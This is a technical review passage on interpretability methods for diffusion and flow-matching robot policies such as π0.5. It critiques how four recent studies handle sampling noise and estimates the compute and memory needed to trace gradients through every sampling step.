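An averaged map should be reported with the number of seeds, whether they were independent or paired, and a measure of how well they agree, such as the share of seeds whose gradient has the same sign as the average. With μ′ = 1 and σ′ = 0.5, this share is 98%, so the average is a good guide to a single call. With σ′ = 5, it is 58%, so the effect on a single call has the opposite sign 42% of the time. Adding seeds makes the average more precise but does not change this share.

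Plotting the scores is more informative than giving one number. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) uses violin plots for features with uncertain measurements. The width of a violin shows how common each attribution value is. *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models* describes a similar practice for simulations, in which analysts compute sensitivity indices for each seed and report their distribution.

To check whether there are enough seeds, the analyst can compute the averaged map again with fresh noise and compare the two maps. Schiller and colleagues include such a repeatability test in their evaluation of uncertainty attributions, but conclude that no single measure is enough to judge the quality of these attributions. In the obstacle example, two batches of 20 seeds will both miss the slope about two thirds of the time, and the two maps will then agree perfectly but have the wrong sign.

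Plotting the actions is a more reliable way to detect switching than looking at the gradients. Twenty runs almost always include paths on both sides of the obstacle, so the plot shows two clusters even when the gradients show no sign of switching. Rare modes need more runs. For a mode that occurs 5% of the time, 59 seeds give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Onoda and colleagues propose an automatic check, based on the fact that a smooth function's output cannot vary much if its gradients are all close to zero. They designed it for training controllers, but it can be adapted to a policy by taking gradients with respect to the noise. For standard normal noise, the gradients are suspect if

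$$\hat v + \varepsilon_v < 2(1-c)\,\mathrm{Var}(a \mid o) - 2\,\lVert \bar g\rVert^2.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the variance of the gradients across seeds, $\bar g$ is their mean, $\varepsilon_v$ allows for sampling error, and c sets how far the function may depart from a simple quadratic. Onoda and colleagues use c = 0.3. In the obstacle example, if no seed in the sample is on the slope, every gradient with respect to the noise is zero, so the left side is 0. The right side is about 560 because the actions have a variance of about 400, so the check correctly raises an alarm.

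If the check or the plot reveals several clusters, one map per cluster should replace the averaged map, along with an estimate of how the observation changes each cluster's probability. Rollouts can follow different routes even if the actions at one moment form a single cluster. *Gaussian Distillation of Flow Policies* (2026) constructs an example in which each call draws its action from a single normal distribution, yet of 128 rollouts from the same start, some pass an obstacle on one side and some on the other. Small random differences early on grow as the robot moves, so finding the two routes requires running whole rollouts.

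## What do current explanation methods measure, and how do they treat the noise?

Four recent studies of diffusion and flow policies explain four different outputs, and only one reports using the same noise on both sides of a comparison. *Look Where It Matters* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2026) maps the attention from a policy's actions to parts of the image. Wulff and Cangelosi measure the error in the predicted velocity. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) follows the robot's movement over whole rollouts, and *Test-Time Improvement of VLA Policies via Selected Diffusion Noise* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2026) compares finished action chunks.

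| Study | Output it explains | Sampling steps | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Attention weights | 3, 6 and 9 of 10 | Four draws per image; which draws enter the map is not reported |
| Wulff and Cangelosi | Error of the velocity against a demonstration | Single flow times; which ones is not reported | Fixed seed; whether paired runs share their noise is not reported |
| Grant and colleagues | Direction of the actions in a rollout | All | Different in simulation, the same on the physical robot |
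| Nguyen and colleagues | Distances between finished chunks | The end of the chain only | Several draws per image; no matching reported |

### Attention weights

In a transformer, attention weights set how much information each part of the input takes from every other part. Cui and colleagues use them in a policy built on $\pi_0$ to choose a region of the image to process in more detail. The policy draws four noises for the current observation, generates a chunk from each, and computes the standard deviation of the gripper's movement across the four chunks. If the standard deviation is low, the robot carries out the average of the chunks. Otherwise, the policy crops the chosen region, encodes it at higher resolution and generates a new chunk.

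The attention map determines the crop. For each of the action expert's 18 layers, Cui and colleagues average the attention matrices over all attention heads and over steps 3, 6 and 9 of the ten sampling steps. They add the identity matrix, which stands for the information each part keeps from the layer before, and rescale every row to sum to 1. Multiplying the 18 results gives

$$M = \tilde M_{18}\,\tilde M_{17}\cdots\tilde M_{1}.$$

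The entries that link the upcoming actions to the 256 image patches form a map of 16 × 16 cells.

The map averages attention over steps before multiplying across layers, so it combines, for example, one layer's attention at step 3 with another layer's at step 9. It doesn't describe any single pass through the network. It also doesn't measure an effect on the action, since a patch can have a large weight and still make little difference to the output. The weights depend on the noise too, because the action expert computes them from the noisy chunk $x_t$. The policy has four such chunks at each step, and the paper does not say whether the map uses one or all four.

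Cui and colleagues judge the method by task success and example images. Average success on LIBERO rose from 94.2% to 98.4%, but most of the gain came from register tokens, extra inputs that give the image encoder somewhere to store global information. With these alone, the average was 97.2%, so cropping added about one point. The example maps highlight the relevant objects, but the policy is trained in part to concentrate its attention inside annotated object regions. Cui and colleagues do not report a more direct test, such as covering the highlighted region and checking whether the action changes more than when another region of the same size is covered.

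### The error at one flow time

Activation patching tests for an effect by intervening in the network. Wulff and Cangelosi run the policy once with the correct instruction and once with an altered one. They then repeat the altered run, replacing one layer's activations (the numbers it computes) with those from the correct run. If this changes the output a lot, the policy uses that layer's information about the instruction.

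The scored output is the flow matching loss used in training, computed on demonstrated chunks. The samples are 10,000 moments from demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks.

Patching needs a separate run for every layer, so they also tried a shortcut called attribution patching, which multiplies the change in activations by the gradient and covers all layers with a single backward pass. They compared the shortcut with true patching on a subset of layers. The two agreed closely for GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but for $\pi_{0.5}$ the correlation was 0.089, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The shortcut failed most clearly when they reversed direction words. It predicted a larger positive effect than for any other change to the instruction, while true patching gave a negative effect. Excluding these reversals from the comparison raised the correlation only to 0.097.

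The gradient gives a linear approximation, which can mislead here because replacing a layer's activations is a large change. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that the approximation gets worse as more layers separate the change from the output. Their result is a reason to check gradient-based attributions inside $\pi_{0.5}$ against real interventions, even if the same method has worked on another policy.

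The loss measures the distance from a demonstration, so it can miss a change in the policy's actions. At t = 0, an exact network predicts the mean action minus the noise. Suppose the mean gripper position is 10 cm with the correct instruction and 12 cm with the altered one, and the demonstrator moved to 11 cm. The loss is 1 in both cases, although the policy's actions have shifted by 2 cm. Over many demonstrations centred on 10 cm, the average loss would rise by 4, so a large sample reveals the shift but not its direction.

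### From one step to the finished action

Explaining a single step is cheaper than explaining the finished action, but the results can differ for two reasons.

$x_t$ comes from a different source when computing the loss than when generating an action. To compute the loss, Wulff and Cangelosi mix the demonstrated action with noise, as in training. At t = 0.9, the mix is nine parts demonstration to one part noise, so the network can infer most of the action without the instruction. When the policy generates an action, $x_t$ contains only the results of its own earlier steps, and the instruction may have affected all of them. The instruction can therefore have a small effect on the loss at a late flow time but a large effect on the finished action.

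The other reason is that later steps partly undo earlier changes. In the one-number example, the exact flow multiplies a small displacement at time t by

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{(1-t)^2 + t^2\sigma^2}}$$

before the action is finished. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, only 10% of a displacement at t = 0 remains at the end, compared with 20% at t = 0.5 and 74% at t = 0.9. Two patches that change the velocity equally can thus have very different effects on the robot. Converting a single-step score into an effect on the action requires the flow time, which Wulff and Cangelosi do not report.

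They report setting every random number generator to seed 42, which makes the experiment repeatable but doesn't guarantee that the correct and altered runs share their noise. They process both runs in one batch, and drawing noise for a whole batch gives each run different noise unless the program copies it. Their code was not yet public when the paper appeared in October 2026. If the noise differed, each patch would also have carried the correct run's noise into the altered run, and the score would include the resulting error. Averaging over 10,000 samples would not remove this error, because activations computed from the wrong noise tend to make the prediction worse every time.

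They also ran no rollouts, so it is unknown whether the robot would have acted differently.

### Replaying one task in another scene

Grant and colleagues measure the robot's actual movement. They record the policy's activations during a successful rollout of one task, then insert them at every call while the robot faces a different scene and instruction. In $\pi_{0.5}$, they overwrite the output of the last two of the action expert's 18 layers at all 50 action positions. They check whether the robot's actions point more in the direction of the recorded task or of the instructed one, excluding near-ties.

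$\pi_{0.5}$ followed the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and SmolVLA did so in 52.1% of 720. Inserting random activations of the same size into $\pi_{0.5}$ gave 50%, the rate expected by chance, so the content of the recording matters.

The gap between the two models is harder to interpret because the experiments differed. The SmolVLA figure averages two kinds of insertion, 78.6% for the action expert and 25.6% for the vision-language model, while the $\pi_{0.5}$ figure covers the action expert only. In SmolVLA, Grant and colleagues also replaced only part of each layer's output. These differences may contribute to the gap, which they attribute to the way SmolVLA interleaves its language model and its action expert. The choice of measure also matters. GR00T N1.5 followed the recorded task 57.0% of the time when judged by the direction of its actions, but 6.7% when judged by the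 direction of the gripper's velocity with ties included.

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the high rate follows almost directly from the method. Overwriting the last layer at every action position fixes the velocity, so neither the camera image nor the current noise can change it. Let $z_A$ be the noise of the recorded call, $a_A$ its action and $v_k$ its velocities. The recorded call and the new one end at

$$a_A = z_A + \delta\sum_k v_k, \qquad a = z + \delta\sum_k v_k = a_A + (z - z_A).$$

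With the recorded noise, the new action matches the recorded one exactly. With fresh noise, the difference between the two noises remains in the action, because the network's output can no longer change with the starting point. Grant and colleagues measured this error as 2.18 and 3.73 for two fresh draws, while the action itself had a length of 1.03.

They did not match the noise in simulation, so this error is present in the 99.6% figure. The figure can be so high anyway because the noise is unrelated to either task. It makes the actions less similar to both recordings without favouring one. A smaller experiment, in which they blended recorded and live activations in $\pi_{0.5}$, supports this explanation:

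| Share of recorded activations | Rollouts that followed the recorded task | Cosine with the recorded task | Cosine with the instructed task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 of 35 | 0.36 | 0.90 |
| 25% | 4 of 35 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| 50% | 34 of 35 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| 75% | 35 of 35 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 35 of 35 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The robot followed the recording most closely with a half-and-half blend, not with full replacement. This could be because the live half still removes some of the starting noise, but Grant and colleagues did not test that.

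On a physical arm, the leftover noise weakened the effect and made the gripper commands too large, so they reused the recorded noise in every call. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without inserted activations, and only once in 48 rollouts with random activations. When they moved the object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 attempts.

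Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy stores movements as fixed positions in the workspace. The test with the moved object is weak evidence for this, because a replayed movement would go to the old position whatever the policy had learned. When no activations were inserted, the policy reached for the object in its new position. They accept that the fixed position is a property of the inserted activations.

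The experiment shows that the action expert's late layers are enough to control the movement. It doesn't separate the effects of the observation and the noise, because the recorded activations depend on both. One could measure how much of the replayed movement depends on the noise by recording the same task twice from the same starting state, with different noise, and inserting each recording in turn.

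### Hiding the object

Nguyen and colleagues compare finished chunks, which avoids the problem of converting single-step scores. Their aim is to pick a good action rather than to explain one. At each call, the policy generates 12 chunks from the real image and 12 more from a copy in which a black box covers the target object. Each chunk i from the real image then gets the score

$$R_i = d_{\text{hidden}}^{(i)} - d_{\text{visible}}^{(i)},$$

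where each d is the average distance to the k nearest chunks in that set. A high score means that the chunk resembles what the policy does when it can see the object and differs from what it does when it can't. The method keeps the three or five chunks with the highest scores, and the robot carries out the smoothest of them.

Average success over nine simulated tasks rose from 63.9% to 72.6% for $\pi_0$ and from 49.5% to 54.5% for GR00T N1.6. On two tasks with physical arms, success with GR00T N1.5 rose from 30.0% to 48.3%. These gains do not establish that the score identifies actions that depend on the object, because on the physical tasks, choosing by score alone gave 43.3% success, while choosing the smoothest chunk, a criterion that ignores the object, gave 46.7%.

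A separate test does show that the policies use the target object. Covering the target with black boxes reduced success to 3.0% for $\pi_0$ and 1.4% for GR00T N1.6. Covering random irrelevant regions left success at 64.0% and 50.0%, so the boxes alone did not cause the failures. The drop is better evidence that the policies need to see the target than for Nguyen and colleagues' interpretation, that the policies rely on misleading background cues. A policy that relied only on the background would have done about as well with the target hidden.

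The score was checked using the Nuisance Mass Ratio from *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), which measures how much of a saliency map's strongest regions lies on irrelevant parts of the image. For GR00T N1.6, the average ratio was 70.1% for ordinary actions, 68.0% for the highest-scoring actions and 75.0% for the lowest-scoring. The order was the same in all four tasks tested, so the score carries some information. However, the improvement over ordinary actions is small, and most of the attribution still falls on irrelevant regions.

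One reason may be the small number of samples. Each chunk has 11 others in its set, and Nguyen and colleagues set k to 6 or 10. With k = 10, the distance covers nearly the whole set, so a chunk can score well just for being typical. Their proof that the score correctly ranks chunks assumes k is a tiny fraction of the number of samples.

The algorithm generates the two sets separately, and its description does not mention reusing the noise. Using the same 12 noises for both sets would also show how hiding the object changes each chunk, without extra runs.

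### The difference between two seeds

None of the four studies includes a basic control: running the method on one observation with two different noises. The difference between the two results shows how much the noise alone can change the output of the method. If the noise is not matched when the observation changes, researchers can attribute a difference in results to the observation only if it is larger than the difference from noise alone.

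In the earlier collision example, the gripper moves to 10 + 2z cm with a bottle in view and to 9 + 1.5z cm without it. The average squared differences between two runs are:

| Comparison | Noise | Mean squared difference |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle in both runs | Different | 8 cm² |
| Bottle in neither run | Different | 4.5 cm² |
| Bottle in one run only | Different | 7.25 cm² |
| Bottle in one run only | Same | 1.25 cm² |

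An investigator who removed the bottle and drew new noise would find a mean squared difference of 7.25 and might conclude that the bottle has a large effect. But two runs with the bottle in view differ by even more. The bottle's effect on the mean can still be recovered by subtracting half of each floor:

$$\lVert \mathbb{E}[a \mid o] - \mathbb{E}[a \mid o']\rVert^2 = D(o,o') - \tfrac12 D(o,o) - \tfrac12 D(o',o')$$

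Here D is the mean squared difference between two runs with independent noise. The result is 7.25 − 4 − 2.25 = 1, which is the square of the 1 cm by which the bottle shifts the mean. The subtraction removes any effect on the spread, so measuring that effect requires a separate comparison.

When the noise is matched, the floor is still useful for judging the size of an effect. The bottle's effect of 1.25 is real, but changing the seed produces a squared difference more than six times as large.

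Cui and colleagues could run this control with almost no extra computation, because their policy already generates four chunks for every image. They would compute an attention map for each chunk and check whether these maps differ less from each other than maps from different scenes do. Wulff and Cangelosi could patch in activations from a second run with the same instruction and new noise. An altered instruction would then count as having an effect only if it changed the loss by more than the new noise did.

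Grant and colleagues come closest to having the control. In their blending experiment, ordinary rollouts of the same task had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with each other, while fully inserted rollouts had a similarity of only 0.55 with the recording. The inserted rollouts therefore matched the recording much less closely than ordinary rollouts match each other, even though the robot was counted as following the recorded task in all 35 cases.

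For Nguyen and colleagues, the control would be to replace the 12 hidden-object chunks with 12 more from the original image, so that the scores vary only by chance. If those scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of the 12 would on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, so a high top score does not by itself show that the object matters.

One pair of seeds is not enough to estimate the noise floor. The effect of the noise varies between scenes, so each observation needs its own estimate from several pairs. If the policy can switch between plans, two seeds may lead to the same plan and make the floor look much lower than it is.

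## What does it cost to trace an action back through every sampling step?

For a policy that takes ten sampling steps, computing the exact gradient of one number in the action takes about as much computation as 30 passes of the action expert, or three times as much as generating the action. With $\pi_{0.5}$ on a recent consumer graphics card, this would take about a third of a second for one seed, and some averaged maps would take minutes. That is too slow for a robot that needs a new action every 20 milliseconds, but an investigator can compute the gradient later if the policy's inputs were stored.

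### The chain rule for a sampler

Each Euler step computes $x_{k+1} = x_k + \delta\,v_\theta(x_k, t_k, o)$, starting at $x_0 = z$ and ending at $x_K = a$. A small change in $x_k$ reaches $x_{k+1}$ directly and also by altering the velocity, so the matrix of gradients for one step is

$$A_k = I + \delta\,\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x}(x_k, t_k, o).$$

The noise enters only at the start, and its effect passes through every step:

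$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z} = A_{K-1}\,A_{K-2}\cdots A_1\,A_0$$

The observation affects the velocity at every step, so its gradient is a sum:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial o} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} A_{K-1}\cdots A_{k+1}\;\delta\,\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial o}(x_k, t_k, o)$$

In each term, the observation changes the velocity at step k, and the matrices carry that change through the remaining steps to the finished action. *FlowDPG* (Shi, Shi et al., 2026) derives the same formula in continuous time for a change in the network's weights instead of the observation.

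A program does not have to build these matrices, which would have 2.56 million entries each for a chunk of 1,600 numbers. It picks one output number y, such as the gripper's final sideways position, starts from the row vector $g_K = \partial y/\partial a$ and works backwards:

$$g_k = g_{k+1} + \delta\,g_{k+1}\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x}(x_k, t_k, o)$$

The last term is a vector-Jacobian product, which one backward pass through the network computes directly. The same pass gives the step's contribution to the gradient with respect to the observation. However, each output number requires its own chain of backward passes, so making a separate map for every number in a chunk would take hundreds of times as much computation as making one map.

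In the one-number example, suppose the observation narrows the action to a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the sampler takes ten steps along the exact velocity. Raising the centre μ by a small amount raises the action by the same amount. The last step accounts for 55% of that effect and the last two for 77%, while the first five together account for 6%. Early changes have little effect because later steps partly undo them. Each step also multiplies the noise by a factor, which falls from 0.90 at the first step to 0.50 at the last. The product of the ten factors is 0.062, which is why the ten-step sampler's actions had that standard deviation in the earlier calculation.

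Multiplying the derivatives from each step can also make the gradient grow. In the obstacle example, 1% of seeds lie on the slope between two paths 40 cm apart, so the action changes by about 1,600 cm per unit of noise on that slope. Ten steps that each multiply the gradient by 2.1 are enough to produce a gradient of that size.

*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this behaviour to that of deep recurrent networks, whose gradients often vanish or explode. It describes a proof that Euler sampling is algebraically equivalent to a kind of recurrent network. It also describes a remedy that adds learned gates to control how much gradient passes through each step.

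Exploding gradients are a bigger problem in training than in explanation, because a single huge gradient can ruin an update to the network. In an explanation, a huge gradient may correctly show that the seed lies near the border between two plans, but it only describes the effect of very small changes to the scene. Tiny gradients for the noise can also be correct, and Chen and colleagues' finding that robot policies mostly shrink differences in noise suggests that they are common.

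### Counting the passes

In training, a backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass. Ten forward and ten backward passes therefore take as much compute as about 30 forward passes, and repeating them for 16 seeds brings the total to about 480. Integrated gradients, a common attribution method, averages the gradient over a series of images that fade from a reference image to the actual one. With 50 such images per seed, the total rises to about 24,000 forward passes.

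The backbone needs fewer passes because all sampling steps and seeds use the same stored keys and values. A program can add up the gradients with respect to these stored values and send the total back through the backbone once per image. Pham, Le and colleagues (2026), in *MambaAct*, measured 39 milliseconds for the backbone of $\pi_{0.5}$ and 75 milliseconds for ten passes of its action expert on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card. Running everything in sequence at those speeds would take about this long:

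| Explanation of one output number | Action-expert passes | Backbone passes | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seed | 30 | 3 | 0.34 seconds |
| Average over 16 seeds | 480 | 3 | 3.7 seconds |
| Average over 16 seeds and 50 images | 24,000 | 150 | 3 minutes |

Adding up the gradients saves time only for the averaged map. To show how the maps differ across 16 seeds, the program must run the backbone backwards once per seed, which raises the total for one image from 3 to 33 backbone passes. Some scenes need far more than 16 seeds for a reliable average.

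The true times may be shorter. Half the computation in a training backward pass goes to gradients for the network's weights, which an explanation does not need. Graphics cards can also process many seeds together. In *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025), $\pi_{0.5}$ took 76 milliseconds to generate one chunk and 115 milliseconds to generate a batch of 16. Computing 16 gradients together would probably also take much less than 16 times as long as computing one, if they fit in memory.

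The compute needed to trace an action back grows in proportion to the number of sampling steps. *Flow Matching in Feature Space for Stochastic World Modeling* (2026) estimates that tracing gradients through a 50-step sampler makes each training iteration take about 50 times as much compute. A policy with fewer steps therefore takes less compute to explain as well as to run. He and colleagues halved the number of steps that $\pi_{0.5}$ needs by starting from an informed proposal, which would also halve the compute needed to trace back through the action expert.

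### Memory

A backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass. Keeping all of them for ten steps and 16 seeds means storing 160 sets. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this much storage as prohibitive for modern image generators. The action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ is smaller, but a robot's onboard computer may still not have enough memory.

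Checkpointing avoids most of this storage. The program saves only the noisy chunk $x_k$ at each step, then recomputes the activations one step at a time as it works backwards. For chunks of 1,600 numbers, the ten saved states take up 64 kilobytes. Recomputing the activations raises the total compute from the equivalent of 30 forward passes to 40, but doesn't change the gradient.

The adjoint method doesn't need the saved states. It treats sampling as a continuous flow and follows the gradient λ = ∂y/∂x backwards in time:

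$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = -\lambda\,\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial x}, \qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial o} = \int_0^1 \lambda\,\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial o}\,dt$$

Its basic version recovers $x_t$ by running the flow backwards from the finished action. With only ten steps, this can lead to a different starting noise, as plain reversal did in the earlier example. With many small steps, the reversal is accurate, but the resulting gradient is for the exact flow rather than the policy's own sampler. Since ten saved chunks take up little space, checkpointing is the better choice for most robot policies.

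### What the shortcuts leave out

Researchers who use these gradients for training have developed several ways to avoid the full chain. The one-number example, with σ = 0.1 and ten steps, shows how accurate they are. The table gives the change in the action per unit change in μ or σ, for a starting noise of z = 1:

| Method | Effect of μ | Effect of σ |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| One-step estimate at t = 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
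| One-step estimate at t = 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.20 |
| Last step only | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| All steps, with gradients stopped between them | 2.39 | 1.29 |

The one-step estimate is the prediction $\hat a = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta(x_t, t, o)$ that Lee and colleagues used in their training penalty. The program differentiates $\hat a$ while treating $x_t$ as fixed. Shi and colleagues show that this replaces the product of later matrices with the identity. If the network is accurate, $\hat a$ equals the average of all finished actions possible given $x_t$.

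At t = 0, this average is the mean action for the observation, so with an exact network a single backward pass would give the gradient of the mean action. Otherwise, estimating that gradient requires averaging over many seeds. In the obstacle example, the single pass would give the correct −3 cm without having to find the rare seeds on the slope. This takes as much compute as three passes of the action expert. The result does not measure how the noise affected a particular action, as the zero in the table shows.

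Trained networks are approximate, and Liang and colleagues found that single-step actions from velocity networks still varied with the noise. The mean action of a ten-step sampler can also differ from the mean that the network predicts at t = 0. An analyst could compute the map for several noises and check whether the maps match, then compare them with the full average in a few scenes. None of the explanation studies discussed earlier did this.

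Other shortcuts use the finished action but trace it back through only part of the chain. Wang, Niu and colleagues describe DRaFT-LV, which differentiates only the last step, and DRTune, which differentiates several steps but stops the gradient from passing between them. Stopping the gradient keeps it from exploding, but also leaves out how later steps correct earlier changes. In the example, this multiplies the calculated effect of μ by 2.4 and that of σ by only 1.4. It would therefore distort a comparison between two objects if one shifts the actions and the other widens their spread.

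Wang, Niu and colleagues propose a compromise for fine-tuning image generators. They run the sampler normally, save its states and recompute only selected steps with gradients. In one version, the gradient passes between two groups of steps through a single matrix, with an adjustable strength. Their methods beat earlier shortcuts on most measures of image quality and human preference.

A training method can work with gradients of the wrong size, as long as they point in a useful direction. Shi and colleagues used the one-step estimate to fine-tune a policy that places earbuds in their case with two robot arms. In 25 test cases, success rose from 64% to 88% before any practice on the robot. This result supports using the estimate for training, but a saliency map needs a more accurate gradient because it compares the sizes of effects.

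Finite differences, such as the matched-noise comparisons described earlier, need no backward pass. At the speeds Pham and colleagues measured, testing the removal of five objects would take just over half a second. Covering the 256 patches in each of three camera images one at a time would take about 90 seconds, because every altered image has to pass through the backbone again. Finite differences are practical for a few specific questions, but gradients are much faster for a full map. Probing directions in the noise, as Ni and colleagues did, does not require running the backbone again.

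Rerunning the policy also measures the effect of a realistic change. Even an exact gradient is only a linear approximation of that effect, and Wulff and Cangelosi found that a gradient shortcut inside $\pi_{0.5}$ bore almost no relation to the effects they measured. Attention weights require almost no extra computation because the policy already computes them, but they do not measure an effect on the action.

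When a policy generates an action in a single step, there is only one step to trace back through. *Latent Policy Steering through One-Step Flow Policies* (2026) compared three sources of gradients for improving a policy. A network trained for one-step generation worked best, followed by an ordinary flow network with gradients through ten steps. Forcing the ordinary network to use a single step worked worst.

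Pham and colleagues cite SnapFlow, a one-step version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that succeeded in 98.8% of LIBERO episodes and ran 3.3 times as fast as the original. Its gradients would take little compute, but they could not explain why the original policy acted as it did on a particular occasion, because the two policies may turn the same noise into different actions. Shi and colleagues also warn that one-step policies can move jerkily when they produce whole chunks, since fresh noise can select a different path from one chunk to the next.

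### Twenty milliseconds per action

At 50 actions per second, a robot has 20 milliseconds for each action. Current VLAs take several times as long to respond even without an explanation:

| Policy | Hardware | Backbone | Sampling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | H100 | 41 ms | 160 ms, 10 steps | 229 ms |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | RTX 5090 | 39 ms | 75 ms, 10 steps | 125 ms |
| SmolVLA | H100 | 26 ms | 163 ms, 10 steps | 189 ms |
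| GR00T N1.7 | RTX A6000 | 60 ms | 80 ms, 4 steps | 140 ms |

The GR00T figures come from *πR²* (Park and Tulsiani, 2026), and the others from Pham and colleagues. The totals for $\pi_{0.5}$ include overheads such as data transfer. Sampling was slower on the H100, a data-centre card, than on the RTX 5090, even though the H100 generated shorter chunks, so the difference probably comes from software and setup. An earlier measurement for $\pi_0$, also on a consumer card, was only 27 milliseconds for ten passes. Estimates of how long an explanation takes therefore depend heavily on the implementation.

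Action chunks allow more time between policy calls. In Pham and colleagues' physical tests, the robot carried out 30 actions at 30 per second before calling the policy again, so calls were a second apart. The computer could fit a one-seed gradient into the time left over. But if it started the gradient after computing the chunk, the robot would have carried out about ten of the 30 actions by the time the result was ready.

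### A backward pass inside the control loop

Real-time chunking, introduced by Black, Galliker and Levine, is the best-measured case of a robot policy computing gradients while the robot moves. The policy starts generating the next chunk of actions before the current one runs out. If generating it takes d control steps, the robot takes its next d actions from the old chunk in the meantime, and the new chunk has to continue smoothly from them.

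At each sampling step, the method computes the one-step estimate $\hat a$ of the new chunk, compares it with the rest of the old chunk, Y, and corrects the velocity:

$$\tilde v = v_\theta + w_t\,(Y - \hat a)^\top \mathrm{diag}(W)\,\frac{\partial \hat a}{\partial x_t}, \qquad w_t = \min\!\left(5,\ \frac{t^2 + (1-t)^2}{t(1-t)}\right)$$

The vector W gives full weight to the first d actions, less weight to later ones and none to those beyond the end of the old chunk. The added term is one vector-Jacobian product, so each sampling step includes one backward pass through the action expert. Black, Galliker and Levine capped $w_t$ because strong corrections made the chunks diverge when the policy used only five sampling steps.

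The backward passes add a noticeable delay:

| Policy | Hardware | Without backward passes | With backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, 5 steps, model only | RTX 4090 | 76 ms | 97 ms |
| $\pi_{0.6}$, 5 steps, full response time | Remote H100 | 108 ms | 135 ms |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, each backward pass added about 4 milliseconds. *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared sampling times on small simulator policies that have no large backbone. Real-time chunking took 2.63 to 2.68 times as long as ordinary sampling for single chunks, and about 2.2 times as long for batches of 32. For a single chunk, a backward pass with respect to the noisy chunk therefore takes about 1.6 times as long as a forward pass. At that rate, the full chain would take as long as about 26 forward passes instead of 30.

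The $\pi_{0.6}$ figures come from *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, December 2025), which describes a version without the backward pass. During training, the network receives the first $d$ actions of the demonstrated chunk without noise and learns to generate the rest. At run time, the first $d$ actions come from the previous chunk. On physical robots that built cardboard boxes and made espresso, this version performed about as well as the original and responded 27 milliseconds faster.

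In simulation, the training-time version did better than the original method at delays of two or more control steps. Black, Ren and colleagues attribute this to the original's linear approximation, which gets less reliable as the method has to match more old actions. The training-time version is less flexible, because it can't give partial weight to later actions and developers have to choose the range of delays in advance.

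The gradient in real-time chunking measures how the estimated chunk would change if the current noisy chunk changed, and the method uses it once to correct the velocity. This gradient never reaches the camera images, as the gradient for a saliency map must. Computing that map also means passing gradients back through the backbone, which has about ten times as many parameters as the action expert. Real-time chunking treats each step separately, whereas explaining the finished action requires carrying gradients through the whole chain of steps.

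*Act to See, See to Act* (2025) computes a gradient closer to a saliency map, taken with respect to the features that a diffusion policy extracts from its observation. Using this gradient at single diffusion steps during training made each pass through the data take 4.6% longer. The policy doesn't use the gradient when controlling a robot, so its response time on an RTX 4090 was almost the same as the ordinary policy's (146.5 versus 145.3 milliseconds). These results suggest that computing single-step gradients for the observation can take little time, but the tests did not include a large backbone or the full sampling chain.

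Real-time chunking could also allow time for a live explanation by making delays less harmful. Black, Galliker and Levine added 0.1 or 0.2 seconds of delay in six physical tasks, and the robot's rate of progress did not fall. The one-step estimate at t = 0 would fit within that range, at about 0.14 seconds, but the full gradient for one seed would not, at 0.34 seconds. The robot would still react later to anything unexpected, and the tasks did not include fast movements such as catching or walking.

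### Explaining the action afterwards

Storing the inputs for every call takes far fewer resources than computing an explanation for every call. An uncompressed colour image of 224 × 224 pixels takes up 150 kilobytes. Three images, the noise and the finished chunk add up to about 460 kilobytes, and the instruction and joint state add very little. At two calls per second, this comes to 3.3 gigabytes per hour. Lossless compression can reduce this total, but lossy compression changes the observation, so the replayed action may differ from the original.

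The log should contain the images as the policy received them. In Pham and colleagues' setup, the cameras recorded images at 640 × 480 pixels and the software reduced them to 224 × 224. Storing the originals instead would take about six times as much space, and a replay would have to resize them in exactly the same way.

In some policies, the observation and the initial noise don't fully determine the action. *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a flow matching policy that adds fresh noise at each of its ten steps, even during evaluation. The policy in *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates an action in one step but adds a second random draw at the output.

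Park and Tulsiani's policy, πR², refines each action over several calls. Each call takes one sampling step, using a fresh reading of the joints and image features that may be several control steps old. After fine-tuning GR00T N1.7 to work this way, Park and Tulsiani could run it 25 times per second on an RTX A5000. Each action then depends on a series of observations, and each observation needs its own term in the sum that explains the action.

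| Policy | What an exact replay needs besides the usual observation |
|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | Initial noise and subtask text |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ with the original real-time chunking | Also the rest of the previous chunk and the delay the program assumed |
| Flow policy with noise at every step | Initial noise and ten later draws |
| Stochastic MeanFlow policy | Both random draws |
| ProAct | Gaussian draw z and the robot's recent actions |
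| πR² | All noise draws, the joint readings and image features used in each call, and the partly refined chunk |

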